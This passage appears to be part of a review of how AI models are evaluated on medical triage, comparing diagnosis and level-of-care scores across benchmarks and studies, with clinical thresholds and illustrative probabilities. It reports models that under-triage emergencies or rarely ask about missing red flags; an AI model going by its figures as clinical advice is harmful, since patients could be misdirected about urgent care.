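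Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues (2026), in *IyàwóBench*, give more examples. Their benchmark contains 200 invented patients with fever at health centers in Nigeria, where a health worker has to treat the patient on the spot or refer them elsewhere. The reference labels fall into three levels:

| Level | Illnesses |
|---|---|
| Treat at the health center | Uncomplicated malaria |
| Refer the same day | Pneumonia, typhoid fever, some cases of sepsis |
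| Refer within an hour | Severe malaria, cerebral malaria, severe pneumonia, bacterial meningitis, other cases of sepsis |

Malaria appears at both the least and most urgent levels, and pneumonia and sepsis each appear at two levels. Several different infections share the most urgent level, so a health worker who can't distinguish meningitis from cerebral malaria can still make the right referral. One author, who also founded the software company behind the project, assigned all the labels from published guidelines, and no panel of physicians checked them. But the distinction between mild and severe malaria doesn't depend on that author's judgment.

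The table also shows that some diagnoses do determine the level of care. The word "severe" in "severe pneumonia" indicates the urgency, while "heart attack" and "bacterial meningitis" need no adjective because everyone who has either one needs a hospital. If a model can confidently reach one of these diagnoses, it can also assign the level of care. The most likely diagnosis is not enough when its name covers a wide range of severity, or when a dangerous diagnosis is possible but not the most likely.

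Other facts that change the level of care aren't part of the disease at all:

- **Speed of change.** A headache that builds up over an afternoon is usually harmless. One that reaches its worst within seconds may be bleeding around the brain.
- **Age.** A healthy adult with a temperature of 38.5°C can usually stay at home, but a baby of six weeks with the same temperature needs urgent assessment.
- **Other illness.** Flu is miserable for most people and dangerous for someone with advanced lung disease.
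- **Living alone.** After a knock on the head, a person can often rest at home if somebody is there to notice confusion or unusual sleepiness.
- **Distance from care.** A woman with vague stomach pain who lives ten minutes from a hospital might reasonably wait to see if it gets worse. If she lives on an island and the last ferry leaves at six, she might not.

The first three change the probability of an emergency, the harm of waiting, or both. The last two change only the consequences of a wrong decision. When someone stays at home, the advice normally includes what to watch for, which makes a mistake less harmful because the person can still go later. This advice helps much less if nobody is watching or help is hours away. Distance also makes a needless trip more of a burden, so it doesn't always favor going.

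### Studies that scored both decisions on the same cases

If diagnosis and level of care are separate decisions, a model's score on one should sometimes change without a similar change in its score on the other. Several studies have tested models on both using the same cases.

The best-known early study, by Levine and colleagues in *The Lancet Digital Health*, tested GPT-3, an OpenAI model that came before ChatGPT. The researchers gave it 48 short vignettes, 12 for each of four levels of care, and compared it with 21 primary care physicians and 5,000 members of the public who could search the internet. *The Triage and Diagnostic Accuracy of Frontier Large Language Models* (Sorich, Mangoni and colleagues, 2024) repeated the test with three newer models.

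| | First diagnosis correct | Correct diagnosis in top three | Triage correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 65% | 88% | 71% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 71% | 98% | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 94% | 98% | 92% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 96% | 100% | 94% |
| Physicians | not given | 96% | 91% |
| Public with internet | not given | 54% | 74% |

GPT-3 named the right disease in its top three far more often than the public did, yet it was no better than them at triage. This gap depends on the scoring, though people usually quote it as evidence that models diagnose better than they triage. The diagnosis scoring was lenient because it allowed three guesses. GPT-3's first guess was right 65% of the time, which is below its triage score. The triage scoring was lenient too, because it only separated urgent cases (emergency or within a day) from the rest. Half the vignettes were urgent, so random guessing would have scored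 about 50%.

Comparing the newer models with each other avoids this problem, because they were all scored the same way. Gemini's first diagnosis was wrong in 14 of 48 cases and GPT-4o's in three, but both triaged 44 correctly. Sorich and colleagues also had the three models read each other's reasoning and vote. This raised the accuracy of first diagnoses to 98%, but triage accuracy stayed at 92%. With only 48 cases, there was little room for improvement, and newer models may have been trained on the vignettes, which were public.

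In *Evaluating large language model workflows in clinical decision support for triage*, Gaber, Shaik and colleagues (2025, first released in 2024) tested several Claude models on 2,000 real emergency department records. They asked for a level on the Emergency Severity Index, up to three medical specialties and up to three diagnoses. Given only personal details and symptoms, Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched the recorded triage level in 62% of cases, named at least one right specialty in 88% and named at least one right diagnosis in 82%. Counting a level one step too urgent as correct raised the triage score to 83%, so the apparent gap between triage and diagnosis again depends on how strict the scoring is.

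When the researchers added vital signs such as temperature and pulse, the same model's exact triage score rose by 2.2 percentage points and its diagnosis score by only 0.1. This makes sense because a fast pulse is often a better sign of how ill someone is than of which illness they have. The diagnosis and specialty scores are less reliable than the triage score because Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the specialty reference labels and judged whether the diagnoses matched, although four clinicians checked a sample of its work.

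Heerschap and colleagues made the most recent comparison, which tested two tools. The first was GPT-5.2, instructed to do the whole triage task. In the second, a statistical model set the urgency from the patient's age, sex, main complaint, answers to yes-or-no questions and history of two common conditions, and a language model wrote the diagnosis separately. They ran each tool 20 times on a small set of dangerous or rare conditions. The table shows how many runs put the right disease first, and for how many cases the tool's most common answer was the correct Emergency Severity Index level.

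| Condition | GPT-5.2 tool: named it | GPT-5.2 tool: right urgency | Statistical tool: named it | Statistical tool: right urgency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke | 63 of 80 | 3 of 4 | 47 of 80 | 4 of 4 |
| Pulmonary embolism | 44 of 80 | 1 of 4 | 21 of 80 | 1 of 4 |
| Heart attack | 58 of 80 | 2 of 4 | 40 of 80 | 3 of 4 |
| Worsening myasthenia gravis | 45 of 80 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 80 | 4 of 4 |
| TTP, a rare clotting disorder | 6 of 100 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 100 | 3 of 5 |

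The statistical tool never named myasthenia gravis, the muscle disease from the MedQA question about double vision, but it assigned the right urgency in all four cases because its calculation doesn't use a diagnosis. The GPT-5.2 tool was better than the statistical tool at naming heart attacks but slightly worse at judging their urgency. Four or five cases per condition are too few to show that the statistical tool is safer, and on 10,030 real emergency visits it matched the recorded level less often than GPT-5.2 did. Heerschap and colleagues conclude only that recognizing a disease and classifying its urgency "do not necessarily align".

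Other recent studies found smaller differences. Mittal and Aggarwal (2026), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested three 2025 models on 40 written cases of eye disease. Claude Opus 4.1 had the most correct diagnoses (35) but the fewest fully correct urgency ratings (30). ChatGPT-5 had 34 and 33. The differences between models were not statistically significant, and the cases included examination findings that a person at home wouldn't have. *Performance of DeepSeek V3.2 and ChatGPT 5.1 in Musculoskeletal Triage*, a study of back pain, found that answers to a structured questionnaire markedly improved the models' preliminary diagnoses, while accuracy on one of the triage measures fell.

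These studies show that a model's diagnosis score or level-of-care score can change while the other stays the same, so a diagnosis score is a poor substitute for measuring level of care directly. They do not show that models are always worse at level of care than at diagnosis. According to the reviews cited in *Safety Audit of a Large Language Model for Lay Self-Triage*, older symptom checkers were usually more accurate at triage than at diagnosis.

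### Could a model with enough knowledge work it out?

Someone might object that exam scores measure medical knowledge, and that level of care follows from that knowledge. On this view, a model that can correctly state which diseases cause chest pain, how common they are and how quickly they kill should also be able to identify who needs a hospital.

Medical knowledge helps with this decision, since a model that didn't know a heart attack can feel like indigestion would underestimate the danger in many patients. But *How do physicians decide to treat* describes treatment decisions as having two steps, estimating the probability of disease and then judging whether the benefits of acting outweigh the harms. Choosing a level of care takes the same two steps, and a diagnosis question tests only part of the first. If one model gives the man with chest pain a 5% chance of a heart attack and another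 gives him 0.1%, both answer "muscular pain" and are marked correct. Under the threshold rule, however, the first should send him to the hospital and the second should leave him at home.

Some evidence suggests that models are weaker on the less likely possibilities. In *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026) took 21 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, through 29 cases step by step. The models did best on the final diagnosis, after the test results were in. They did worst on the differential diagnosis, the list of conditions that could explain the symptoms at the start, where they often failed on more than 80% of questions. That figure overstates their weakness, because one missing or extra item failed the whole answer and the researchers left optional reasoning settings off. Still, applying the threshold rule requires that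 early list, including the conditions that are unlikely but dangerous.

The second step requires judging how bad each possible mistake would be, which depends only partly on medical facts. Research can establish how much a six-hour delay raises the risk of dying from a heart attack, but not how many needless visits are worth making to prevent one death. *The conundrum of acute chest pain in general practice* makes this point about referrals, arguing that the acceptable ratio should be discussed publicly, including outside medicine.

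Doctors differ in how many emergencies they will accept missing. The Dutch general practitioners would mostly accept missing between 0.5% and 2.5% of serious heart problems. Most American emergency physicians want to miss fewer than 1%, and many want fewer than 0.5%. They work with different patients and tests, and the Americans also have to worry about lawsuits, in which payouts for a missed case typically exceed $100,000. Two doctors with identical exam scores could agree that a patient has a 1% chance of an emergency and still disagree about what to do, if one uses a threshold of 0.5% and the other 2%.

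Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues (2026) go further in *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care*, arguing that models learn to produce probable text and helpful answers, and that neither part of this training represents how much worse a missed catastrophe is than an unnecessary scan. Several of them work for the company Atman Labs. Their claim is probably too strong, because the text that models learn from includes triage protocols and a great deal of advice from doctors, all of which reflects somebody's judgment of how bad each kind of error is. The 2024 models could hardly have matched physicians on Levine's vignettes if they had learned nothing about when to be cautious. So a model may well be able to assign levels of care, but a diagnosis score isn't evidence that it can, because a model could earn the same score without weighing the harms of different errors.

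Some exam questions require the candidate to weigh the consequences of being wrong. In the licensing exam's rabies question, vaccination is correct even though the man may not have been infected, because a few injections are a minor burden compared with the disease. A benchmark made up entirely of such questions would come much closer to testing level-of-care assignment.

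## Complete exam cases and incomplete patient accounts

A candidate who answers the rabies question has to weigh the consequences of a mistake but doesn't have to find out that a dog bit the man, because the question stem includes the bite, the continent where it happened and the number of days since. If the same man asked a chatbot only how to look after a healing wound, nothing in his message would point to rabies.

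People who write exam questions already know the answer, so they can include the history, examination findings and test results that lead to it. They also include details that rule out the other options. In the MedQA question about painful urination, the patient has no tenderness over the kidneys when examined, which counts against a kidney infection. A man at home can't easily check for this himself, and he might be too embarrassed to mention Cancun.

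Li, Sanchez and colleagues (2026), in *Green Shielding*, call such questions "information-complete". They write that real patients' messages are often shorter, contain less clinical information and fit several plausible explanations. Even in a doctor's office, the history comes out gradually in conversation. *MTDiag* (2026), a dataset of diagnostic conversations, lists the usual problems: patients misunderstand questions, forget things and struggle to describe what they feel.

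If an exam stem doesn't mention a fever, the candidate can assume that there was none or that it doesn't matter, because hiding a decisive fact would be unfair, but a chatbot user who doesn't mention a fever may still have one.

### Removing information from MedQA questions

Li and colleagues measured how much GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, depends on the details in the question stem. They took 949 diagnosis questions from MedQA, hid the answer options and asked the model to name the disease. Then they removed either the test results and vital signs or the history of the symptoms.

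| Version of the question | Correct |
|---|---|
| Complete, with answer options | 82.1% |
| Complete, without options | 59.9% |
| No options, no test results or vital signs | 51.3% |
| No options, no symptom history | 38.0% |

Removing the test results and vital signs lowered accuracy by about nine percentage points, and removing the symptom history lowered it by 22. This is partly encouraging for chatbots, because a person at home can describe symptoms. But even the 51.3% depends on symptom histories written by an exam writer who included the telling details. Hiding the answer options lowered accuracy as much as removing the symptom history did, and chatbot users don't supply answer options.

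Lim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Susceptibility of Large Language Models to User-Driven Factors in Medical Queries*, ran a similar experiment on eight older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They sorted MedQA's 1,273 test questions into 604 about diagnosis, 386 about treatment or management, 227 about basic science and 56 about prevention. They excluded the basic science questions, then removed one of six kinds of information at a time from the rest. Accuracy fell most when they removed physical examination findings or test results, and least when they removed demographic details, such as age and sex, or incidental details, such as who came with the patient.

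The two studies differ on whether symptoms or test results matter more. Lim and colleagues kept the answer options and included questions about treatment. They removed current symptoms and past history separately, so some of the patient's account always remained. On a harder set of practice questions, they too found that the symptom history mattered most.

A model can usually answer a MedQA question without knowing the patient's age or other demographic details, but the right level of care for a fever can depend on the patient's age.

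Neither experiment shows that a model would be unsafe with a patient. When the deciding test result is removed from a case, the most sensible answer may be that there isn't enough information yet, but that answer is scored as an error.

### A headache with the red flag left out

Sivanathan and colleagues base their argument against unsupervised AI triage on an invented patient. A 41-year-old woman tells a triage chatbot that she has had a headache since yesterday. She says little and leaves out that it began while she was lifting a suitcase and within seconds became the worst headache she had ever had. The chatbot doesn't request this information. It suggests a tension headache or migraine and, when prompted, includes a subarachnoid hemorrhage, which is bleeding around the brain, among the possibilities. It then advises against a lumbar puncture, in which a doctor draws fluid from the lower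 back to look for blood, and assigns her to routine follow-up.

The model correctly interpreted the information it had, and Sivanathan and colleagues see the danger entirely in what it didn't ask. They call the missing skill "reasoning from silence," which means recognizing that a patient may not have mentioned a symptom because nobody asked about it. They argue that a clinician with a limited history considers more diagnoses, investigates at a lower level of suspicion and asks questions before deciding. They conclude that safe triage depends on seeking out what the patient hasn't said, and that exam questions can't test this because the stem is already complete.

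Their paper makes an argument and does not report an experiment. Eight of its 13 authors list the company Atman Labs as an affiliation, and the paper declares no conflict of interest.

Some made-up numbers show why asking matters more here than general caution does. Suppose that 1% of people who report a headache since yesterday have a bleed around the brain. Suppose also that the pain came on suddenly for 80% of those with a bleed and 5% of the others, and that half of the people with a sudden headache don't say so unless someone asks. Among people with a bleed, 60% will then say nothing about a sudden onset: the 20% who didn't have one and half of the 80% who did. Among the others, 97.5% will say nothing. The probability of a bleed in someone who hasn't mentioned a sudden onset is

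(0.01 × 0.6) / (0.01 × 0.6 + 0.99 × 0.975) ≈ 0.6%

Asking changes it a great deal:

| Sudden onset | Probability of a bleed |
|---|---|
| Not mentioned, and nobody asked | 0.6% |
| Denied when asked | 0.2% |
| Confirmed when asked | 14% |

The woman's 0.6% risk is below the 2% threshold from the chest pain example, so a model that applied the rule perfectly using all these numbers would not send her to the emergency department. But two-thirds of the people with a bleed who hadn't mentioned a sudden onset would confirm it if asked, which would put them far above the threshold. Sending everyone with such a headache to the hospital would also catch these cases, but 99% of the trips would be unnecessary.

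### A thousand simulated consultations

Sivanathan and colleagues support their view mainly with *Medical errors in large language models revealed using 1,000 synthetic clinical transcripts* (Auger and Scott, 2026). Auger and Scott, from Imperial College London, built a simulator of patients with headache or facial pain. For each patient, the simulator picked one of 33 diagnoses and generated facts that met its official criteria. A scripted doctor asked questions, and a language model answered as the patient. Some patients rambled, some gave one-word answers, and others had poor memories or limited English.

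The researchers then varied how much the doctor asked. A complete transcript covered 40 clinical features, and the shortest covered eight. GPT-5.2 and the smaller GPT-5-mini read the transcripts and answered questions about diagnosis, tests, treatment and follow-up.

GPT-5.2 included the right disease in its list of possible diagnoses 97.5% of the time when it had the complete history. The list averaged about five entries and didn't get longer when most of the history was missing.

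The models could answer yes, no or "inappropriate to decide from current information" for a CT scan, an MRI scan and a lumbar puncture. For follow-up, they had to choose the emergency department, a review within 24 to 48 hours, an appointment in one to six months, or self-management. These four options are close to levels D, C, B and A, respectively. Auger and Scott counted either of the two least urgent options as unsafe for conditions that threatened life or sight.

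| | GPT-5.2, complete history | GPT-5.2, 20% of history | GPT-5-mini, complete history | GPT-5-mini, 20% of history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Inappropriate to decide" on a test | 5.2% | 13.8% | 3.5% | 7.2% |
| Unsafe follow-up for an emergency | 7.0% | 42.9% | 9.3% | 54.8% |

Sivanathan and colleagues report that the rate at which a model recognized that it could not yet decide rose from 5.2% to 13.8%. These figures apply to the three tests, not to the level of care, where under-triage rose much more steeply. When the transcripts contained 40% of the history or less, both models rejected a lumbar puncture in every case of subarachnoid hemorrhage that would typically call for one, even when they had listed the hemorrhage as a possible diagnosis.

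The level-of-care result is hard to interpret because the models could not ask anything and the follow-up question had no option for insufficient information. Most headaches are harmless, so a model might reasonably choose routine follow-up when a transcript contains nothing alarming. Every transcript also ended with a normal neurological examination, a reassuring finding that a chatbot user wouldn't have. There were only about 42 emergencies at each level of completeness, and Auger and Scott report no results from doctors who read the same transcripts.

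The answers about tests are better evidence of overconfidence, because the models could reply that they had too little information but rarely did. For follow-up, they could also have chosen the cautious option of a review within 48 hours, but they chose less urgent care as they were given less information.

Real people also leave out information. Sivanathan and colleagues summarize a randomized study of 1,298 members of the public in which three older models identified the relevant condition in 94.9% of scenarios when given curated text, but in fewer than 34.5% when participants described the scenarios in conversation. The participants did no better than a control group without the models. In *Analyzing New Research on LLMs and Patient Triage*, a commentary from the University of California, San Francisco, Ranji attributes these results partly to people who gave incomplete information or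 misread the replies, and partly to models that gave too much weight to a single term or responded inconsistently to similar symptoms.

### Cases revealed in stages

Hua and colleagues designed *CARE-Bench* to test whether a model recognizes when it doesn't yet know enough. The benchmark has 500 cases, which together contain 1,059 rounds. In each round the model sees everything the patient has disclosed so far and writes a reply, which can communicate one of four actions:

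| Action | When it is correct | Closest level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for more information | A missing fact is needed to choose a level | None yet |
| Self-care or monitoring | The person doesn't need a clinician now | A |
| Nonurgent care | A clinician should assess the person, without urgency | B |
| Urgent care | The person needs same-day or emergency care, or delay is otherwise unsafe | D and the more urgent part of C |

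Suppose a person writes, "I feel dizzy. What should I do?" The correct response is to ask for more information and give brief safety advice in the meantime. If the person then reports weakness on one side of the body, they need urgent care. If they had skipped lunch and recovered quickly after eating, self-care might be enough.

In another case, the patient first describes severe abdominal pain from a couple of weeks ago, frequent urination and continuing back pain. In the next round, the patient also reports blood in the urine, weakness and nearly fainting when standing up, which makes urgent care the right answer.

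Hua and colleagues tested 11 models on 269 rounds that they had held back. The unprompted version gave the models only the patient's words, and the prompted version added a short instruction to be brief, safe and action-oriented. The main score was macro-F1, which averages the separate scores for each action and is also used in PubMedQA. A program that always recommended nonurgent care would score about 13%.

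Unprompted scores ranged from 31.2% to 50.4%, and prompted scores from 46.9% to 63.4%. The instruction helped 10 of the 11 models. Llama 4 Scout had the best unprompted score and Claude Haiku 4.5 the best prompted one, but the margins of error overlap too much for a reliable ranking.

Asking was the correct action in 74 of the 269 rounds. The models asked in only 19.0% of their unprompted replies to these rounds and 33.5% of their prompted ones. The most common mistake was to recommend nonurgent care straight away, which happened in 35% of unprompted replies and 42% of prompted ones. The models were much better at recognizing an emergency once the patient had described it, correctly advising urgent care in 72.9% of unprompted replies and 75.8% of prompted ones.

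The instruction made most models more likely to send people to a clinician, whether or not they needed one. The table gives prompted results for five of the 11 models. Missed care means the reply didn't recommend a clinician to someone who needed one. Unnecessary care means the reply recommended a clinician when the correct action was to ask or to advise self-care.

| Model | Macro-F1 | Missed care | Unnecessary care |
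|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 63.4% | 17.8% | 35.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.8% | 4.8% | 48.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 50.3% | 5.5% | 56.9% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 49.6% | 9.6% | 68.3% |
| Gemini Pro | 46.9% | 63.7% | 14.6% |

When Hua and colleagues scored only the last round of each case, after the patient had disclosed everything, average prompted accuracy on the public half of the test was 73.9%, compared with 58.4% over all rounds. The last-round score is slightly inflated because asking a question is rarely the correct action in a last round. The models chose the correct action in every round in only 34.9% of cases. A benchmark that presents only the finished case would miss many of the errors made in earlier rounds, which can matter a great deal if the person follows the advice and closes the app.

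One weakness of the benchmark is that GPT-5.5 rebuilt the cases from real and simulated consultations and patient messages, and also coded the replies, including its own. A doctoral student in public health screened the flagged cases, and a medical trainee reviewed those that needed clinical judgment. In a check of 120 coded replies, one reviewer agreed with GPT-5.5 on 95% and the other on 85%. Another weakness is that the invented patients cooperate, disclosing useful facts in a sensible order, which real patients may not do.

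The figure of 33.5% depends on how GPT-5.5 coded replies that mix advice with questions. When Hua and colleagues gave ChatGPT the dizziness message, the reply told the person to sit down, listed the symptoms that should prompt a call to 911 and explained some common causes before asking four questions. They count this as a poor response because a dizzy person may not read that far. That seems fair, but a list of emergency symptoms partly serves the same purpose as a question. The woman with the headache might have gone to the hospital if the chatbot had told her that any headache that peaks within seconds requires it. The test also limited replies to 300 tokens, so questions at the end could be cut off. The limit may have affected 14.3% of unprompted replies but only 4.0% of prompted ones, so it can't explain most of the failures to ask.

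### Triage from a growing conversation

In *CARE-Bench*, new facts arrive in one or two short updates, but a triage nurse has to pick them out of a longer conversation. In *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can do the same. They used 425 simulated nurse-patient conversations based on real emergency department records and 50 written by emergency clinicians. Six models assigned an Emergency Severity Index level after the first four turns, when the patient had said what was wrong, and again after a quarter, half, three-quarters and all of the remaining conversation.

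The researchers measured agreement with the reference labels by weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. It counts an error of two levels four times as heavily as an error of one. When the models read the complete written records behind the simulated conversations, they scored between 0.592 and 0.701. Every model scored lower at every checkpoint of the conversations, and scores did not improve significantly as the conversations went on.

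In another experiment, using 50 of the simulated conversations, the models and three expert clinicians decided at each checkpoint whether to assign a level of care or wait for more information.

| | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.295 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.280 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.215 |
| Qwen-3.5-27B | 0.195 |
| Two smaller models | 0.016 and 0.009 |
| Clinicians | 0.887 to 0.929 |

The range for clinicians comes from the paper's abstract, and the detailed results include one clinician at 0.943. Most models chose a level of care a quarter or half of the way through the conversation, while the clinicians tended to wait for later turns. The clinicians' high scores show that the simulated conversations contained enough information to assign the right level, so missing facts can't explain the models' low scores.

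Srirag and colleagues traced the problem to the opening complaint. Deleting the first four turns changed the models' agreement with the reference labels at every checkpoint, but deleting later turns made almost no difference. Yet the models could find important facts in the later turns. When asked to list red flags in those turns, Claude and GPT-5.5 agreed on an average of 3.8 per simulated patient at the most urgent level and 1.8 at the least urgent.

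The researchers also measured the probability that each of the four open models assigned to the correct label. This probability typically fell to between a half and a sixth of its starting value as the conversation went on, even though evidence for the correct label was accumulating.

The study's main tests were run with the models' extended reasoning switched off, but switching it on made the four larger models worse. The setting also differs from a chatbot's, because the nurse asks all the questions and takes the patient's vital signs. The study therefore tests whether models use new information, not whether they ask for it. A chatbot would need to do both. If the woman with the headache mentions the suitcase in her sixth message, the chatbot has to change its advice.

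### Whether chatbots ask for what is missing

A chatbot, unlike an exam candidate, can ask questions, but some tests don't let it. The headache simulation used finished transcripts, and one triage test banned clarifying questions. A model might do better in an ordinary conversation than in these tests, because it could ask how suddenly the pain began.

*CARE-Bench* did allow questions, but most replies that should have included one didn't. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, a smaller study by Afrasyab (2026), found the same weakness in Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Afrasyab, a physician at the company Kinvectum, took conversations from HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of health chats, and deleted the second half of the user's last message. A good reply would ask a question, express uncertainty or point out the missing information.

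Two independent clinicians reviewed 50 of the replies. The stricter one judged 52% to be appropriate and the other 70%. Language models judged 66% to 84% of the same replies appropriate, more than the stricter clinician did, so studies that rely only on AI judges may overstate how well chatbots handle missing information. The deletions were crude. Many cut a word in half, and some removed nothing of clinical importance. For the 28 replies where Afrasyab judged that the deletion had removed important clinical information, the clinicians' figures were slightly lower, at 46% and 68%.

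Models can choose sensible questions when that is clearly their task. In *ELICITED* (2026), where they played the triage clinician, most identified a similar set of high-priority questions early in the interview. But a model can ask sensible questions and still miss facts it needs. *Hx2Dx* (2026) compared diagnosis from complete cases with diagnosis from an interview the model conducted, and every model did worse in the interview. GPT Luna 6 had the highest accuracy on complete cases, 83.9%, but its accuracy fell by 36.5 percentage points when it had to gather the facts.

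*MedRoundsQA* (2026) found drops of 13 to 39 points, even though the models had up to 20 turns. HuatuoGPT, a medical model, covered the largest share of the relevant facts, but that was only 37%, and it ended 96% of its interviews too early. Kimi-K2.5 covered just 14% but had the best accuracy, 42%, so a model can sometimes name the disease without a thorough history. That is less reassuring for level of care, because a fact the model didn't ask about may be the red flag. None of these interview studies of diagnosis scored the level of care directly.

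Better questioning seems possible. *MedClarify* (2026), a system that picks each question for the information it is likely to provide, diagnosed incomplete cases more accurately than a model that asked no questions and one that asked them without a plan. Sivanathan and colleagues cite mixed evidence. In one study, prompting a model to gather more history lowered its diagnostic accuracy by as much as 11.3%. But in a randomized study of 13,917 people, chatbots that interviewed users systematically before suggesting a diagnosis did better than chatbots that let the user lead. Their lists of possible diagnoses were also more accurate than those of clinicians who read the same conversations.

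This is the strongest evidence that the problem can be fixed, but it concerns diagnosis. Sivanathan and colleagues point out that accuracy on everyday illness doesn't establish safety in rare emergencies. They make a similar criticism of a study in which AMIE, Google's diagnostic chatbot, interviewed 100 urgent-care patients before their clinic appointments. Staff had already established that none of them needed emergency care, so the study couldn't show whether AMIE would have asked the woman with the headache how quickly the pain came on.

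## How models score when level of care is the question

A direct test of level-of-care assignment needs both emergencies and cases that can wait, with physicians deciding which is which. Several groups published such tests in 2026. *AcuityBench*, released in May, explains most fully where its reference labels come from. Later studies test newer models and other kinds of software.

### The latest results

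Hua and colleagues released *CARE-Bench* in August. In its prompted version, GPT-5.5 and HuatuoGPT-o1 earned almost the same macro-F1 but made very different mistakes:

| | GPT-5.5 | HuatuoGPT-o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Macro-F1 | 50.3% | 50.2% |
| Failed to advise urgent care when the patient needed it | 9.8% | 56.9% |
| Advised urgent care when the patient didn't need it | 16.5% | 0.5% |

The test included 51 urgent rounds. GPT-5.5 missed five of them and HuatuoGPT-o1 missed 29. In the other 218 rounds, GPT-5.5 raised 36 false alarms and HuatuoGPT-o1 raised one.

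A better score can also come with more dangerous errors. Prompting raised Claude Haiku 4.5's macro-F1 from 44.5% to 63.4%, one of the two largest gains, partly because its rate of unnecessary care fell from 61.8% to 35.0%. But the model's rate of missed care rose from 6.2% to 17.8%, and it missed 12 urgent rounds instead of eight.

In November, Heerschap and colleagues reported the direction and size of errors for their two hospital triage tools. On 10,030 emergency visits, the GPT-5.2 tool matched the reference level on the Emergency Severity Index 57.5% of the time, and the statistical tool did so 42.8% of the time. Their over-triage rates were similar, at 29.5% and 27.4%. The gap in accuracy came from under-triage, which was 13.1% for the GPT-5.2 tool and 29.8% for the statistical tool.

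The GPT-5.2 tool gave too low an urgency to 67.1% of the patients at level 1, the most urgent. It placed almost all of these at level 2, which is still near the front of the line. The statistical tool placed 45.1% of the same level 1 patients at level 3 or below, where they might wait much longer.

Humans also make triage errors. *ELICITED* cites a study of more than five million emergency department visits in which hospital staff mistriaged 32.2% by the researchers' definition, but only 3.3% counted as under-triage, the dangerous kind of error. *ELICITED* and that study define errors differently, so their percentages aren't directly comparable.

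*Triage Accuracy of Jev and Open-Weight System One Decision Models* (Bontrup, 2026) tested decision models, which give a probability for each triage category instead of free text. This makes their answers easier to score. The best of 16 models triaged 72.1% of 233 synthetic cases correctly. On 10,000 real cases, the highest agreement with an existing triage algorithm was 56.1%.

A probability is useful because the threshold rule needs one, and it lets two clinics use the same model but send people to the hospital at different levels of risk. Given only a user's demographics, main complaints, risk factors and answers about red flags, the best model reached an AUROC of 0.87, which means it would rank a random emergency above a random non-emergency 87% of the time. At an error margin of 5%, it could classify about half of users as emergencies or non-emergencies, and the rest would have to answer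 more questions. Bontrup concludes that decision models could shorten symptom questionnaires but shouldn't replace the software that currently assigns the level.

### What AcuityBench contains

Linzmayer and colleagues, at Columbia University, collected 914 cases from five public sources:

| Source | Cases | Labels kept from the source | Labels from the new panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench conversations | 369 | 139 | 230 |
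| Posts on Reddit's r/AskDocs forum | 362 | 0 | 362 |
| Vignettes from the ChatGPT Health test | 78 | 78 | 0 |
| Synthetic messages to a doctor's office, with health records | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Vignettes from the 2015 symptom checker audit | 45 | 30 | 15 |

A source's label was kept when its definition matched a level on the four-level scale. Each remaining case went to five of 20 recruited emergency physicians, who rated it without seeing one another's answers. The reference label was normally the middle rating, so a case rated B, C, C, D and D became a C.

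*AcuityBench* removed 76 HealthBench cases before the panel started. Eight were in Spanish or French, and the rest contained too little information to support a label. One of these read only "infant crying 2 hours". Removing it makes sense if every case needs a level, but a worried parent might type that, and the best reply would be a question. *AcuityBench* therefore measures how models handle reasonably informative messages.

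### How often physicians agree

The physicians disagreed about many of the remaining cases. Linzmayer and colleagues measured this disagreement by defining the distance between two ratings as the square of the number of steps between them. The distance from B to C is 1, and the distance from B to D is 4. A boundary label counts as both of its levels, so the distance from "C or D" to D is 0.

Five ratings make ten pairs, and a case was classed as ambiguous if the average distance over those pairs was more than 0.75. Suppose three physicians choose D and two choose C. Six pairs differ by one step, so the average is 6/10 = 0.6 and the case counts as agreed. If four choose D and one chooses B, four pairs differ by two steps, which puts the average above 0.75 and makes the case ambiguous. A disagreement between two neighboring levels was never enough to make a case ambiguous.

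Of the 667 cases that the panel labeled, 450 counted as agreed and 217 as ambiguous. The researchers summarized the agreement in each group with Krippendorff's alpha, a standard measure for several raters:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the average distance between two ratings of the same case. D_e is the average distance that would result from shuffling the ratings randomly among the cases. If physicians always agree, D_o is 0 and alpha is 1. If ratings of the same case differ as much on average as ratings of unrelated cases, alpha is 0.

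| Cases | Number | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed | 450 | 0.863 |
| Ambiguous | 217 | 0.041 |
| All | 667 | 0.545 |

The physicians agreed closely on two-thirds of the cases and hardly at all on the other third. The gap between 0.863 and 0.041 is partly due to the researchers having already sorted the cases by how much the ratings differed. That sorting doesn't affect the overall alpha of 0.545, which is still low. Researchers who use alpha often want at least 0.8 and treat about 0.67 as the minimum for even tentative conclusions.

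In every ambiguous case, the highest and lowest ratings were at least two levels apart. In 70 cases they ran from A to D, so one physician would have told the person to stay at home and another would have sent them to the emergency department immediately. Disagreement was most common on the Reddit posts, which are the cases most like what people type into a chatbot. Of the 362 Reddit posts, 133 were ambiguous.

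An exam key cannot record such a split. Exam writers look for questions with one best answer, so they would normally drop a question that divided qualified doctors this badly, but a chatbot has to answer the disputed cases too.

#### What the disagreements are about

An emergency physician from outside the panel reviewed 20 of the most disputed cases. For each case, GPT-5.4 had already seen the panel's ratings, chosen a level and described what the disagreement depended on. The reviewer chose the same level as the panel's median rating in six cases and as GPT-5.4 in ten, but rated GPT-5.4's descriptions of the disagreement 4.75 out of 5 on average.

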